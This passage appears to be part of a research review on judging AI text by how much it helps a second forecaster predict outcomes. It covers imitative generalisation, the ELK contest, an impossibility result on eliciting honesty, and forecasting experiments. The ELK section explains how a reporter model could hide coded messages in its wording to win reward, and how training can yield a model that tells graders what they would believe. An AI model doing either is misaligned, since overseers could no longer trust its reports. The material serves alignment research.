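| Knows the source's record | +0.28 bits | +0.28 bits |
| Assumes the source is right 80% of the time | +0.28 bits | −0.92 bits |
| Thinks either kind of source equally likely | 0 | 0 |

The reader who can't tell the two kinds of source apart would learn quickly. After seeing one claim come true, they should put an 80% probability on the source being the reliable kind, and the next claim should move their forecast from 50% to 68%.

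A claim can help predict an outcome without being true or even being about that outcome. If a model wrote about cats whenever unemployment was going to rise and about dogs whenever it was going to fall, an ideal reader who knew this pattern could predict which way unemployment would move.

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) bases measures of text quality on mutual information because of the data-processing inequality. This theorem implies that nobody can increase the information in a text by rewriting it without learning more about the subject. Padding and a confident tone therefore give an ideal reader no more information. But a reversible change, such as swapping every "yes" and "no", loses no information, which is why the reliably wrong source does so well.

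Real readers are not ideal, and their expected uplift has two more terms:

expected uplift = I(C; Y | B) + (reader's error before) − (reader's error after)

Each error is the average number of bits the reader loses because its probabilities differ from the ideal reader's. A claim can therefore produce uplift just by correcting the reader's bad initial probabilities. If someone gives heads a 90% probability on every toss of a fair coin and then reads that the coin is fair, they gain 0.74 bits per toss on average. That claim is true and useful, though it contains no information about any particular toss.

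Usefulness is a much better sign of truth when readers take words in their ordinary sense and have had no chance to learn the source's habits. In the table, the reader who trusts both sources does badly with the false one. A person or a general-purpose model reading an unfamiliar text roughly meets these conditions. The conditions are harder to maintain if developers train the model under test to raise the score, especially if the second forecaster learns alongside it.

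### Imitative generalisation

One proposal from alignment research makes people the readers and adds a separate check on plausibility. Paul Christiano devised it, and in 2021 Beth Barnes explained a simplified version called *imitative generalisation*. They were worried about questions whose answers people can't check. If developers train a model only on questions people can answer, it may learn to give the answers people would give, even when it could give more accurate ones.

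Barnes's example is about dog breeds. A set of photos, D, has correct labels, and another set, D′, has none. The people available to label D′ don't know the breeds. Every husky in D happens to stand on snow, but some of those in D′ stand on grass. A neural network trained on D could easily learn that a photo with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky, and would then fail on grass. Imitative generalisation would go as follows:

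1. Search for the text z that has the highest value of log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where the sum runs over the photos x in D and their labels y. P(z) is how plausible people find the text, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that people give to the correct label if they accept the text.
2. Give the winning text to people and have them label a sample of D′.
3. Train a model to imitate those people, and use it on the rest of D′.

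People couldn't judge every candidate text against every photo, so models trained to imitate their judgments would do most of the scoring in the first step. The people would mostly compare pairs of options, which is easier than stating probabilities.

The sum in the first step is uplift in the logarithmic score, up to a constant, because people's forecasts without any text don't depend on z. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and the rule about white pixels both fit D perfectly, so uplift alone can't separate them. The plausibility term favours the first because people find the rule about pixels absurd. People generalised from snow to grass, and the final model only has to imitate them on photos of the same kind as those they labelled.

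Imitative generalisation seems better than training an AI to predict and to explain itself, with a penalty for explanations that look suspicious. That training doesn't tie the explanation to the reasoning that produced the prediction. In imitative generalisation, people predict from the text, so a text that sounds good but doesn't help them predict scores badly.

The plausibility term counts only once, while every photo adds to the other term. A text that people consider a million times less plausible than its rival still wins if it makes each of 1,000 labels 1.4% more probable than the rival does. But when two texts fit equally well, the result depends entirely on which one people find more plausible. The clergymen who consulted LatGPT in 1543, for example, would have given a very low prior to a moving Earth.

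Barnes regarded the idea as closer to a research proposal than to an algorithm, and listed several difficulties:

- Searching over long texts is hard.
- Words may be a poor way to convey what a network has learned. Explaining how to recognise a breed is probably much harder than showing examples, and a labeller who ticks off written features may do worse than one who just looks.
- The models may not be good enough to imitate people's judgments.

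One way around the problem with words is to let z be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". But someone could label the snow detector "husky detector" without making any prediction worse, and people would have to notice that ears, tail and coat contribute nothing to its response. The size of z is also a problem, because a person needs only the relevant part of z to label one photo but would somehow have to assess all of it to judge how plausible it is.

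### Usefulness to another AI

People read slowly, so an obvious alternative is to use another AI as the second forecaster. Many entrants suggested this in a contest held in early 2022 by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Christiano. The Center's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI to report what it knows about things people can't observe.

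In the Center's standard example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. A thief may have taken the diamond and placed a picture of it in front of the camera, using a screen. The footage would look normal, though the AI may know the diamond is gone. Developers train a *reporter* to answer questions about what the AI knows. They want a *direct translator*, which would answer that the diamond is gone, but they may get a *human simulator*, which gives whatever answer a person watching the footage would believe. Both give the same answers in the cases people can check.

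Rewarding the reporter for being useful to a *person* fails here because the person's forecast is checked against the camera footage, not the diamond. Somebody who hears that the thief has taken the diamond may predict that the camera will show an empty pedestal. Somebody who hears that the diamond is safe will predict that the camera will show a diamond, which it does. The false answer is therefore more useful, even though the person takes it at face value.

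An AI used as the second forecaster has no reason to share the person's assumptions. In the most common version of the proposal, it reads the reporter's answers and tries to guess the internal state of the AI that guards the diamond. The answer "The diamond is gone" gives it new information about that state, while a human simulator's answer mostly repeats what the footage already shows. In other versions, the second forecaster predicts future observations or protects the camera from tampering.

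The Center's first counterexample is that the reporter can hide a code in its phrasing. If an answer contains 20 places where either of two synonyms would do, the choice of synonyms can carry 20 bits, enough to pick out one of a million messages. The honest answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit. The reporter could also encode a message in its yes-or-no answers to questions that people can't answer themselves. With a good code, it can earn a high reward even if its answers contain nothing true about the diamond. The Center believes such channels are essentially always available, and gave only honourable mentions to proposals with no defence against them.

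Entrants suggested two main kinds of defence. The first limits the information that an answer's wording can carry, for instance by removing everything but the meaning or by asking only questions with a few possible answers. The second requires the answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter can't invent each one separately. One prize-winning design, by Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, would penalise answers that are long or needlessly varied.

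The Center's harder counterexample defeats these defences. The reporter describes a complete and consistent world that fits everything people can see, but it uses the code to choose which such world to describe. For example, it could encode its message in details of events on the dark side of the Moon, which affect none of the other answers. Developers could exclude such irrelevant questions, but when tampering is possible, what people can see also leaves many relevant details unsettled, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The reporter might then call the diamond safe because "safe" is the next symbol in its message.

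It is unclear whether a reporter could do this efficiently. The Center called this possibility a substantive additional assumption, and awarded prizes to proposals that would fail only if it were true. These arguments also concern the worst case, in which two AIs learn together under pressure to communicate. The risk is much lower when testers give a finished model's text to an unrelated second forecaster, since the two have had no chance to develop a shared code.

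### Scoring what a text says

Another way to keep codes out is to fix the meaning of a text before scoring it. *Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) does this by turning the text into answers to a list of questions, then applying a proper scoring rule. Wu and Hartline tested the method on students' reviews of one another's homework in a course, treating the instructor's reviews as the truth. A language model first summarised the instructor's reviews of one assignment into a list of points, such as whether a proof lacks its base case. It then recorded whether each student's review agreed with each point, disagreed with it or didn't mention it. The prior for each point was the share of homework it applied to.

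The scoring rule pays more for surprising news. For a mistake found in 20% of the homework, the rule gives these scores (higher is better) in the form that Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) use in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*:

| What the student's review says | Mistake present | Mistake absent |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake is there | 1 | 0.375 |
| Nothing about it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The mistake is not there | 0 | 0.625 |

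A reviewer does best to report the mistake when they think its probability is above 20%, to deny it when they think it is below 20%, and to stay silent if they know only the usual rate. A reviewer who is always right averages 0.70, a silent one 0.50, and one who is always wrong 0.30. So unlike the ideal Bayesian reader, this method penalises a source that is reliably wrong, because it treats each statement as true.

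Wu and Hartline found that their text scores matched the instructor's marks for the reviews better than scoring rules applied to the students' numerical ratings did. The text scores also matched the students' overall grades better than the instructor's marks for the reviews did. The method is limited for forecasting because it assumes that a reviewer either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing beyond the prior. That assumption suits homework, but a forecaster's knowledge usually lies somewhere in between. The method also needs a true text to compare with, which for a forecast could be a later account of what happened.

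Proper scoring rules differ in how much weight they give to each point, and a rule can be proper while rewarding trivia. Lu and colleagues therefore search among proper rules for the one that best matches human scores. The rule they found matched instructors' scores better than Wu and Hartline's rules did. It seems sensible to require properness before fitting human opinion, because human opinion alone is easy to game. Lu and colleagues note that when a language model simply compares a student's review with the instructor's, made-up comments can raise the expected score.

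Xu and colleagues tested this weakness more broadly, on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They damaged texts, for instance by deleting every other sentence, and checked whether the scores fell. They also tried to inflate scores without adding content, such as by appending the same empty sentences to every text. Scores from language models used as judges matched human ratings best but were easy to manipulate. Measures based on mutual information were harder to manipulate, and the most robust one compared texts statement by statement.

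One of the damaging changes in their test reverses a review's verdict, say from accept to reject, and keeps everything else. If every review were changed this way, an ideal reader would lose no information, for the same reason as when "yes" and "no" are swapped. A practical measure can penalise the reversal, and so tie the score to truth, only because the language model it uses is an imperfect reader that still interprets "reject" in the ordinary sense.

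### What feedback can't guarantee

All these methods score what a model says. When developers also train on the score, they hope the model will become honest in general, including on questions nobody can score. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large class of training methods can't guarantee this.

They separate honesty from truthfulness much as Evans and colleagues do. Their first result is that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable AI with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding correct answers looks like a way to reward honesty.

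Problems arise with new kinds of questions. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an AI learns to say whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer grades its answers. Later it meets code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Training might have taught it to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineer would say. If the engineer made no mistakes during training, both policies earned the same reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may then produce the second policy, provided the training method doesn't favor one AI over another when they perform equally well in training. If the engineer did make mistakes, and they followed a pattern that the AI could learn, *every* AI that performs optimally will imitate the engineer.

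Using events in place of the engineer helps, because an event's outcome doesn't depend on a grader's blind spots. But somebody still has to record the event, and an automatic resolver makes some mistakes regularly enough for a model to learn them. The larger problem is that no event will settle some questions. A model trained on thousands of resolved forecasts might answer a philosophical question with its best judgment or with whatever its readers would accept, and its forecasting record would be the same either way.

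The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that a dishonest result is possible, not likely. It doesn't cover methods that examine the AI's internals, or methods that favour honest systems for reasons other than their performance in training. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables. They note that without this assumption it is hard even to say what an honest answer would be.

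### Predicting without understanding

Another objection is that a model can predict well without understanding anything. The best-known evidence is *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity.

Vafa and colleagues simulated solar systems with up to ten planets and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each planet's next position. The model had 109 million parameters and was trained on 10 million sequences. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position on solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system. Its force predictions elsewhere along the orbits were poor.

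Next they repeated the exercise on a larger scale and searched for the formula that best described the network's forces. Five samples of solar systems yielded five different formulas, all nonsense. In one of them the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is a mass, so distance had no effect. The same search recovered Newton's law every time for a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

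Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal moves. When they trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. It had apparently tracked only as much of the board as its task required.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits to details of the design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, whose order the network had to learn. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then internally represented each orbit's ellipse accurately, in line with Kepler's description of orbits. When the researchers limited its input to the last two positions, it represented the force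 used in Newton's theory instead.

This strengthens the objection in one way, because the networks that used more points and fitted ellipses to them made more accurate predictions than those that calculated forces. An ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. A test of orbit forecasting would therefore have ranked Kepler's method above Newton's.

There is some doubt about how to measure what a network has learned. Vafa and colleagues tested their network by training it further, but according to *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), this kind of training can corrupt the physics a model has already learned. Liu and colleagues read the internal state directly, which works only if researchers know what to look for. Both groups also used small networks trained only on orbits, so their results are weak evidence about current general-purpose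 models.

The logical point is still valid, and the best reply is that it counts against narrow tests. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa notes that Kepler and Newton did about equally well on one task, but Newton's ideas carried over to others. Questions about tides or cannonballs would have quickly shown the difference. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) similarly treats understanding as a matter of degree. Tycho Brahe could extend his tables of planetary positions, Kepler could derive the positions from ellipses, and Newton could derive the ellipses from a law of force.

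Testers who want to reward understanding should give a text to a second forecaster and score it on how much it helps with questions far from the one that prompted it. For example, a forecaster can apply Newton's law to the tides, but can't do the same with a table of Mars's positions, however accurate it is. Testers have to think of those questions, though, and two theories that agree about everything observable will always get the same score.

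### Would the test have favoured Copernicus?

The history suggests that a test against the world would have done less to reveal the truth in 1543 than the LatGPT example implied.

*Science Education in the 21st Century* (2018) describes Copernicus's model as no more accurate than the geocentric one. Copernicus still believed that heavenly motions were made up of circles, so he needed epicycles, small circles whose centres move along larger ones, to fit the data. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024) points out that the simplest Sun-centred model, with no epicycles, would have predicted worse than the best model of the time. *Physics and science* (2020) says Copernicus's model was simpler than the geocentric one, but *Science Education in the 21st Century* counts more epicycles in it.

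A second forecaster who already had tables based on the ancient astronomer Ptolemy's geocentric model would therefore have gained almost nothing from Copernicus's tables. More fundamentally, *Physics and science* shows that a change of coordinates turns a picture of planets circling the Sun into one with the Earth at rest. The change is reversible, so both descriptions contain the same information about where the planets will appear.

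Other observations could distinguish between the theories, but they came late. In 1610 Galileo saw that Venus goes through a full set of phases, which ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement but not Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should also appear to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers first measured this shift in 1838, 295 years after Copernicus published his theory in 1543. If a tester in 1543 had asked whether anyone would detect the shift by 1600, the answer would have been no, and the true theory would have lost points unless its supporters had added, as Copernicus did, that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible.

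According to *Modeling the History of Astronomy* (2013), astronomers had accepted the Sun-centred system by the 18th century, before the measurement was made, because it fitted Newton's physics much better than Brahe's system did. Kepler's tables of 1627 had also given better predictions, but they needed elliptical orbits as well as a central Sun. Predictions depend on a combination of claims, so a true claim may not improve them until somebody supplies the others. LatGPT's cautious answer, that the theory might be true depending on its predictions, was a good one. A score based on the next few years of planetary positions would not have shown which theory was true.

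### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have long disputed whether it matters that a theory predicted facts before they were known instead of being built to fit them afterward, which they call *accommodation*. In the 1840s William Whewell held that successful predictions of new facts support a theory especially strongly, and John Stuart Mill replied that they mostly impress the uninformed.

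The discovery of Neptune soon gave Whewell's side a strong example. Astronomers inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit that an unseen planet existed, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune about one degree from its calculated position. But Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculation Galle had used, later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, and Vulcan does not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the irregularity in 1915. Physicists count this among the best early evidence for the theory, even though astronomers had known about the irregularity for more than fifty years.

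John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill in 1921. He argued that how well a hypothesis fits the evidence is a matter of logic and doesn't depend on when someone thought of the hypothesis.

In 1988 Patrick Maher answered with an example about coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, writes down a theory that lists all the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person calls all 99 tosses correctly in advance and then predicts heads. Both accounts fit the same data and make the same forecast, but only the second person deserves to be believed. The first person only copied results they had already seen. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is one in 2⁹⁹, so the second person almost certainly has a method that works.

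Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave a related explanation in 2004. Someone who already has the data can keep adjusting a theory until it fits everything, including the noise, and such a theory will predict badly. Nobody can adjust a theory to fit data they haven't seen. On this view, whether the data came before or after the theory matters only as evidence of how someone arrived at the theory. Einstein's theory had nothing that could be adjusted to fit Mercury's orbit, so it mattered little that the observation was old.

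This moderate position seems right for AI, and it makes advance prediction more important for AI than in physics. When a physicist publishes a derivation, colleagues can check whether the result was built into the assumptions. A language model may have read about the outcome in its training data, and nobody can yet reliably trace how it arrived at a claim. A correct account of last year's election may therefore show only that the model read the results. It matters much less whether the outcome was already known when the model supplies a derivation that others can check step by step, with few assumptions and nothing tuned to the answer.

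## Experiments that give a model's text to a second forecaster

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes an experiment in which TruthSeekingGym's developers tested uplift as a measure of predictive usefulness, and the measure failed. The model under test answered a question. A second forecaster, also a language model, predicted outside information relevant to that question, such as the outcome of web searches, both with and without the answer in its context.

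Different second forecasters only partly agreed about which answers were useful. The uplift scores also had zero correlation with the models' LMArena ratings, which the developers treated as their gold standard. The developers suspect that spurious correlations between tokens were so widespread that the second forecaster's probabilities were meaningless.

The post doesn't spell out how this would happen, but an invented example shows one way. Suppose the question is about monetary policy and the hidden search result reads "The Federal Reserve left its target rate unchanged on Wednesday." Language models find a word more probable if it, or words that often accompany it, appeared a moment ago. Any answer about the Federal Reserve therefore makes "Federal", "Reserve" and "target rate" more probable, and only "left" and "unchanged" depend on what the answer predicted. Three answers might change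 the log probability of the sentence like this:

| Answer | Change from topic words | Change from "left" and "unchanged" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, predicts no change in rates | +3.0 | +0.7 | +3.7 |
| Short, predicts a cut | +3.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| Long, covers every consideration, predicts nothing | +4.5 | 0 | +4.5 |

The wrong answer scores well above zero, and the vague answer gets the best score, even though the test was meant to catch vagueness. Repeated vocabulary also affects some second forecasters more than others, which might be why they disagreed.

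### Was LMArena a fair yardstick?

On LMArena, people ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the answer they prefer. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead means people prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

These ratings measure what people like, and people may like an evasive answer. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* lists excessive concern with acceptability as a separate failure, so a good measure of predictive usefulness need not agree closely with LMArena. There is similar evidence from research on human forecasters. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used language models to score the reasoning in forecasters' written explanations and compared these scores with human ratings. The features that made an explanation look good were not always the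 ones that made it informative about accuracy.

Still, stronger models usually know more and also win more votes, so one would expect some positive correlation. Another measure in the same project, mutual predictability, did track LMArena well. It measures how well a fixed judge model can predict a model's answers from its answers to other questions. The length or style of the answers didn't explain the correlation. The number of models also matters, since with ten models, for example, a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.6.

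The test's lack of correlation with LMArena is therefore only weak evidence against it. Accuracy on resolved forecasting questions would have been a fairer comparison, and the developers already had eight models' Brier scores on such questions.

The disagreement between second forecasters seems more damaging, because it doesn't depend on any outside measure. If the scores from two of these forecasters correlate at only 0.2, and their errors are independent and equally large, neither set of scores can be expected to correlate above about 0.45 (the square root of 0.2) with anything else. Some disagreement is legitimate, since a claim may be new to one forecaster and familiar to another, but a test can't rank models if the ranking depends mainly on which forecaster reads their answers.

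### Hidden endings of equations

In May 2026 Ranard got a similar signal to work by choosing a much narrower target. A program split 1,363 displayed equations from 138 recent physics and mathematics papers, each at a symbol near the middle, such as an equals sign. The model under test read the first part of the equation and the 10,000 characters before it, then wrote a prediction of what came next.

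The second forecaster then saw the equation completed with this text, followed by the same equation again up to the cut, and assigned a probability to the true ending. This layout encourages the forecaster to copy, so if the text matches the true ending exactly, the forecaster should give that ending a probability close to 1. Ranard tried two models as the second forecaster, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, with a trillion. If the two agreed, the result would be less likely to be a quirk of one model.

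The score was likelihood lift, the gain in log probability per token, with one change. Ranard replaced any log probability below −2 with −2. If λₜ is the log probability of the t-th token of the true ending and T is the number of tokens, the clipped score is

(1/T) Σ max(λₜ, −2)

A natural logarithm of −2 corresponds to a probability of about 13.5%, so the score treats any token less probable than that as if it had that probability.

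Ranard introduced the limit because a good forecast can make the second forecaster overconfident. After several tokens match the forecast, the second forecaster gives a high probability to the forecast's next token. If the paper then presents the same mathematics slightly differently, the paper's next token might get a probability of only 0.1%, a log probability of −6.9. That one token would cancel a gain of 0.2 on each of 34 others.

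A toy example shows the effect. The true ending is X + A + B, and the forecast might give the terms in that order, swap the last two, or contain a wrong symbol. With Qwen3-8B as the second forecaster, the average log probabilities per token were:

| Text shown to the second forecaster | Unclipped | Clipped at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| X + A + B (exact) | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| X + B + A (reordered) | −0.71 | −0.41 |
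| X + Y (wrong symbol) | −3.24 | −0.90 |
| A sentence saying that some equations with sums follow | −1.95 | −1.10 |
| Nothing | −3.31 | −1.54 |

The reordered forecast loses points where the order differs, but it still helps predict the text after that. Once the true text had reached "X + A +", the second forecaster gave B a probability of 99% with the reordered forecast, up from 64% with no forecast. When Ranard made X + B + A the true ending instead, the reordered forecast raised the probability of the last symbol from 3% to 86%.

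The table also shows a drawback of clipping. Without clipping, the forecast with the wrong symbol scores much worse than the neutral sentence, but with clipping it scores better. The clipped score also isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose one symbol has a 90% chance of coming next and another has 10%. A forecaster that reports those probabilities averages −0.295, while one that reports complete certainty in the likelier symbol averages a better −0.2. This did little harm in Ranard's study, because Ranard didn't train the models under test on the score. Models trained on it might learn to write with too much confidence.

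### Controls for nearby text and for priming

In the toy example, the second forecaster did better when shown even the wrong forecast than when shown nothing. So Ranard mainly compared forecasts with an equal-length control, in which the second forecaster instead read the passage just before the equation in the paper. A forecast that does no better than this control is no more useful to the second forecaster than text copied from the paper.

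Every model beat the control under both second forecasters. With Qwen3-8B as the second forecaster, the clipped lift over the control was 0.166 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without reasoning and 0.201 at its highest reasoning setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 0.18 at both settings tested, and OpenAI's much smaller GPT-5.4 nano scored between 0.08 and 0.11. More reasoning gave a higher average for each of the three models.

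Without clipping, GPT-5.5 still beat the control, but GPT-5.4 nano fell below it under both second forecasters, so whether GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts helped at all depends on softening large losses. The models ranked in the same order under several other ways of softening those losses, so the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of −2.

The scores for individual equations are also noisy. GPT-5.5 had a slightly better average at its highest reasoning setting than at its medium setting, but with Qwen3-8B, the highest setting did better on only 39% of the equations. Ranard therefore recommends using the score to compare models over many examples, not to judge individual forecasts. This is a serious limitation for evaluating particular claims.

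A stricter control tested whether the text was merely priming the second forecaster, for instance by getting it used to the notation. Ranard fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict endings from nearby text alone, then tested it on papers it hadn't seen. Changing a model's weights is generally a more flexible way to prime it than changing its input, so this control should capture most of what a forecast could achieve without predicting anything. The gains over showing nothing were:

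| What helped the second forecaster | Gain in clipped score per token |
|---|---|
| Nearby text, equal length | 0.096 |
| Nearby text, three times as long | 0.164 |
| Fine-tuning on nearby text, no forecast | 0.200 |
| GPT-5.5's forecast, highest reasoning setting | 0.298 |
| The true ending itself | 0.569 |

GPT-5.5's forecast achieved about half the gain of the true ending, but nearby text of the same length achieved a third of the forecast's gain. If the forecast had been compared only with giving no text, its whole gain would have been attributed to GPT-5.5. The fine-tuned control covered only 220 equations from 25 papers, on which GPT-5.5's forecasts beat it by 0.082 (standard error 0.013) and GPT-5.4 nano's did not beat it. GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts may still have contained useful information, since they beat the equal-length control, but priming could account for their whole effect.

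Even the stricter control would not catch a model that mixes a real forecast with wording chosen to prime a particular second forecaster, or that finds odd strings that exploit that forecaster's quirks. Models that never trained together are unlikely to share a hidden code.

Ranard's target is also text in a paper, not an event. A mathematically correct forecast loses points if its notation differs from the paper's, and a forecast can gain points by correctly anticipating an author's mistake. Ranard acknowledges that the score mixes mathematical reasoning with knowledge of how physicists write. The benefit from extra reasoning doesn't show how much each contributes, because a model could use that reasoning to work out the author's conventions.

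### Why one test worked and the other failed

The two studies differ in several ways, so any explanation for their different results is partly guesswork. The most likely one is that the forecasters had to predict different things. An equation's context often determines much of its ending, but many different search results could be relevant to the same question, and each could be worded in many ways.

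Ranard's second experiment supports this explanation. In it, models predicted longer passages of mixed prose and mathematics at 661 places in 40 papers. The lift for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting was 0.035 over the first 50 tokens, about a sixth of its lift on equations, and fell to 0.011 over 400 tokens. The test still separated GPT-5.5 from GPT-5.4 nano but could no longer reliably distinguish GPT-5.5's reasoning settings. Web pages are probably even harder to predict than these passages.

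The purpose of the text probably matters too. Ranard's models knew exactly what they had to predict and wrote it in the form in which it would appear. In TruthSeekingGym, a model's answer to a question had to help predict search results that were only related to that question, so a correct and useful answer could easily share few words with them.

Ranard's controls may have helped by removing some of the gain from topic vocabulary, and clipping may have helped by limiting the effect of a few improbable tokens. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes only a comparison with and without the answer. But Ranard's signal on prose was still weak with a similar context control and the same clipping, so adding them to TruthSeekingGym would probably not have been enough.

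Ranard's test was also easier to pass. The score only had to rank GPT-5.5 above a much smaller model, and higher when it reasoned more, as one would expect. Agreement with LMArena is a harder test because LMArena compares models from different companies by people's preferences.

A promising way to avoid problems with tokens is to ask the second forecaster an explicit question and give it a false version of the text as a control. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) did this with an AI system that repeatedly edits a program and keeps a written account of which changes work and why. A second forecaster, which had not designed the edits, predicted which types of question the program would answer better or worse after each edit. It read the real account with that edit's result removed, a scrambled account, or no account. The scrambled account had the same length, format and vocabulary as the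 real one, but its statements about causes and effects were false.

On every measure, predictions were best with the real document, second best with the scrambled one and worst with no document. The scrambled document helped despite its false statements, perhaps because its format reminded the second forecaster to consider what an edit might break. The gap between the real and scrambled documents is better evidence that the content was informative, because vocabulary can't explain it. Ning and colleagues use donor explanations for a similar purpose in scientific experiments. The test covered only edits from the same runs that produced the documents, so it doesn't show that the lessons would hold elsewhere.

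### Models that read each other's forecasts of events

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested models on 202 yes-or-no questions about real events, taken from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters. The questions had already resolved, but Metaculus had published them after the models' training data ended. Three models forecast each question separately. Each model then read all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revised its own forecast.

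After GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read each other's reasoning, the logarithmic score of their median forecast improved by about 4%, from 0.501 to 0.481 (lower is better; p = 0.017). All three had the same background information. When each had different information, the gain was about the same but not statistically significant. Three copies of a single model did slightly worse after reading each other's reasoning, though these changes could easily be chance.

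The copies are a useful control because they also had a second attempt and more text to read. They didn't improve, which suggests that the gain came from something the other models contributed. The evidence is still weak, because Schneider and Schramm ran four such comparisons without correcting for the number of tests, and a simple correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. The experiment also can't show whether the models learned from each other's arguments or just moved toward each other's numbers.

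More surprisingly, the background information itself made no clear difference, although Schneider and Schramm had extracted it from human forecasters' comments and thought much of it looked relevant. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) also found no measurable improvement when models saw the human crowd's current forecast, even though that forecast is informative. If models like these served as second forecasters, an uplift of zero could easily mean that they failed to use a good claim. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of what they read.

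### People who consult an AI assistant

The best-known experiment with people as second forecasters is now mainly of historical interest, because it used models from 2023. For *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues recruited 1,152 people online in November 2023. Participants forecast six numbers for the end of December, such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble, and could exchange up to 25 messages with an AI assistant as they worked. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or didn't use their assistant, which left 991.

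Schoenegger and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of three assistants:

- A *careful* assistant based on GPT-4-Turbo, with instructions to follow the habits of superforecasters, such as starting from how often similar events happen.
- An *overconfident* assistant based on the same model, with instructions to be too sure of itself and to ignore such base rates.
- A control assistant based on an older and much weaker model, with instructions not to give forecasts.

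They measured each person's error as the distance between forecast and outcome, trimmed extreme values, and divided by the standard deviation in the control group so that they could average errors across the six questions. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the careful assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the overconfident one (28% lower). Both reductions were highly significant, but the difference between the two assistants was not.

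One question distorted this result. It asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency, and many people seem to have confused it with Bitcoin's price. The median forecast was 100,000 times higher with the overconfident assistant than in the other groups, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave the question out only after seeing the data. *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), the final journal version, reports the same figures.

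It still seems odd that a deliberately bad adviser should help. Schoenegger and colleagues also asked both assistants for their own forecasts, and the results for the six questions give a partial explanation:

| Question | Careful assistant's own forecast | Overconfident assistant's own forecast | Error, control group | Error with careful assistant | Error with overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
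| US transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Commercial flights | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| AI papers published in a month | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Migrants crossing the Mediterranean | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

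The overconfident assistant helped its users most clearly on the questions where its own forecast was least wrong. Its forecast for migrants was nearly six times the true number, and its users did hardly better than the control group on that question. On the rouble, they did slightly worse than the control group. This pattern fits the idea that people who know little about a subject benefit from any figure of roughly the right size. For example, someone with no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day may be wrong by a factor of ten, so a figure that is 46% too high would help a lot. But the pattern rests on only six questions, and people cannot simply have copied the assistants, because then the careful assistant would have helped more on every question.

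Bad advice can also hurt a group's forecast more than it hurts its members' individual forecasts. When many people guess independently, their errors partly cancel out, but not if everyone has consulted the same biased source. Without the Bitcoin question, the error of the group's median forecast was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the careful assistant and 0.28 with the overconfident one. The overconfident assistant improved individual forecasts on average but nearly doubled the error of the group's forecast. With the Bitcoin question included, the overconfident assistant improved the group's forecast too.

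### The claim and the conversation

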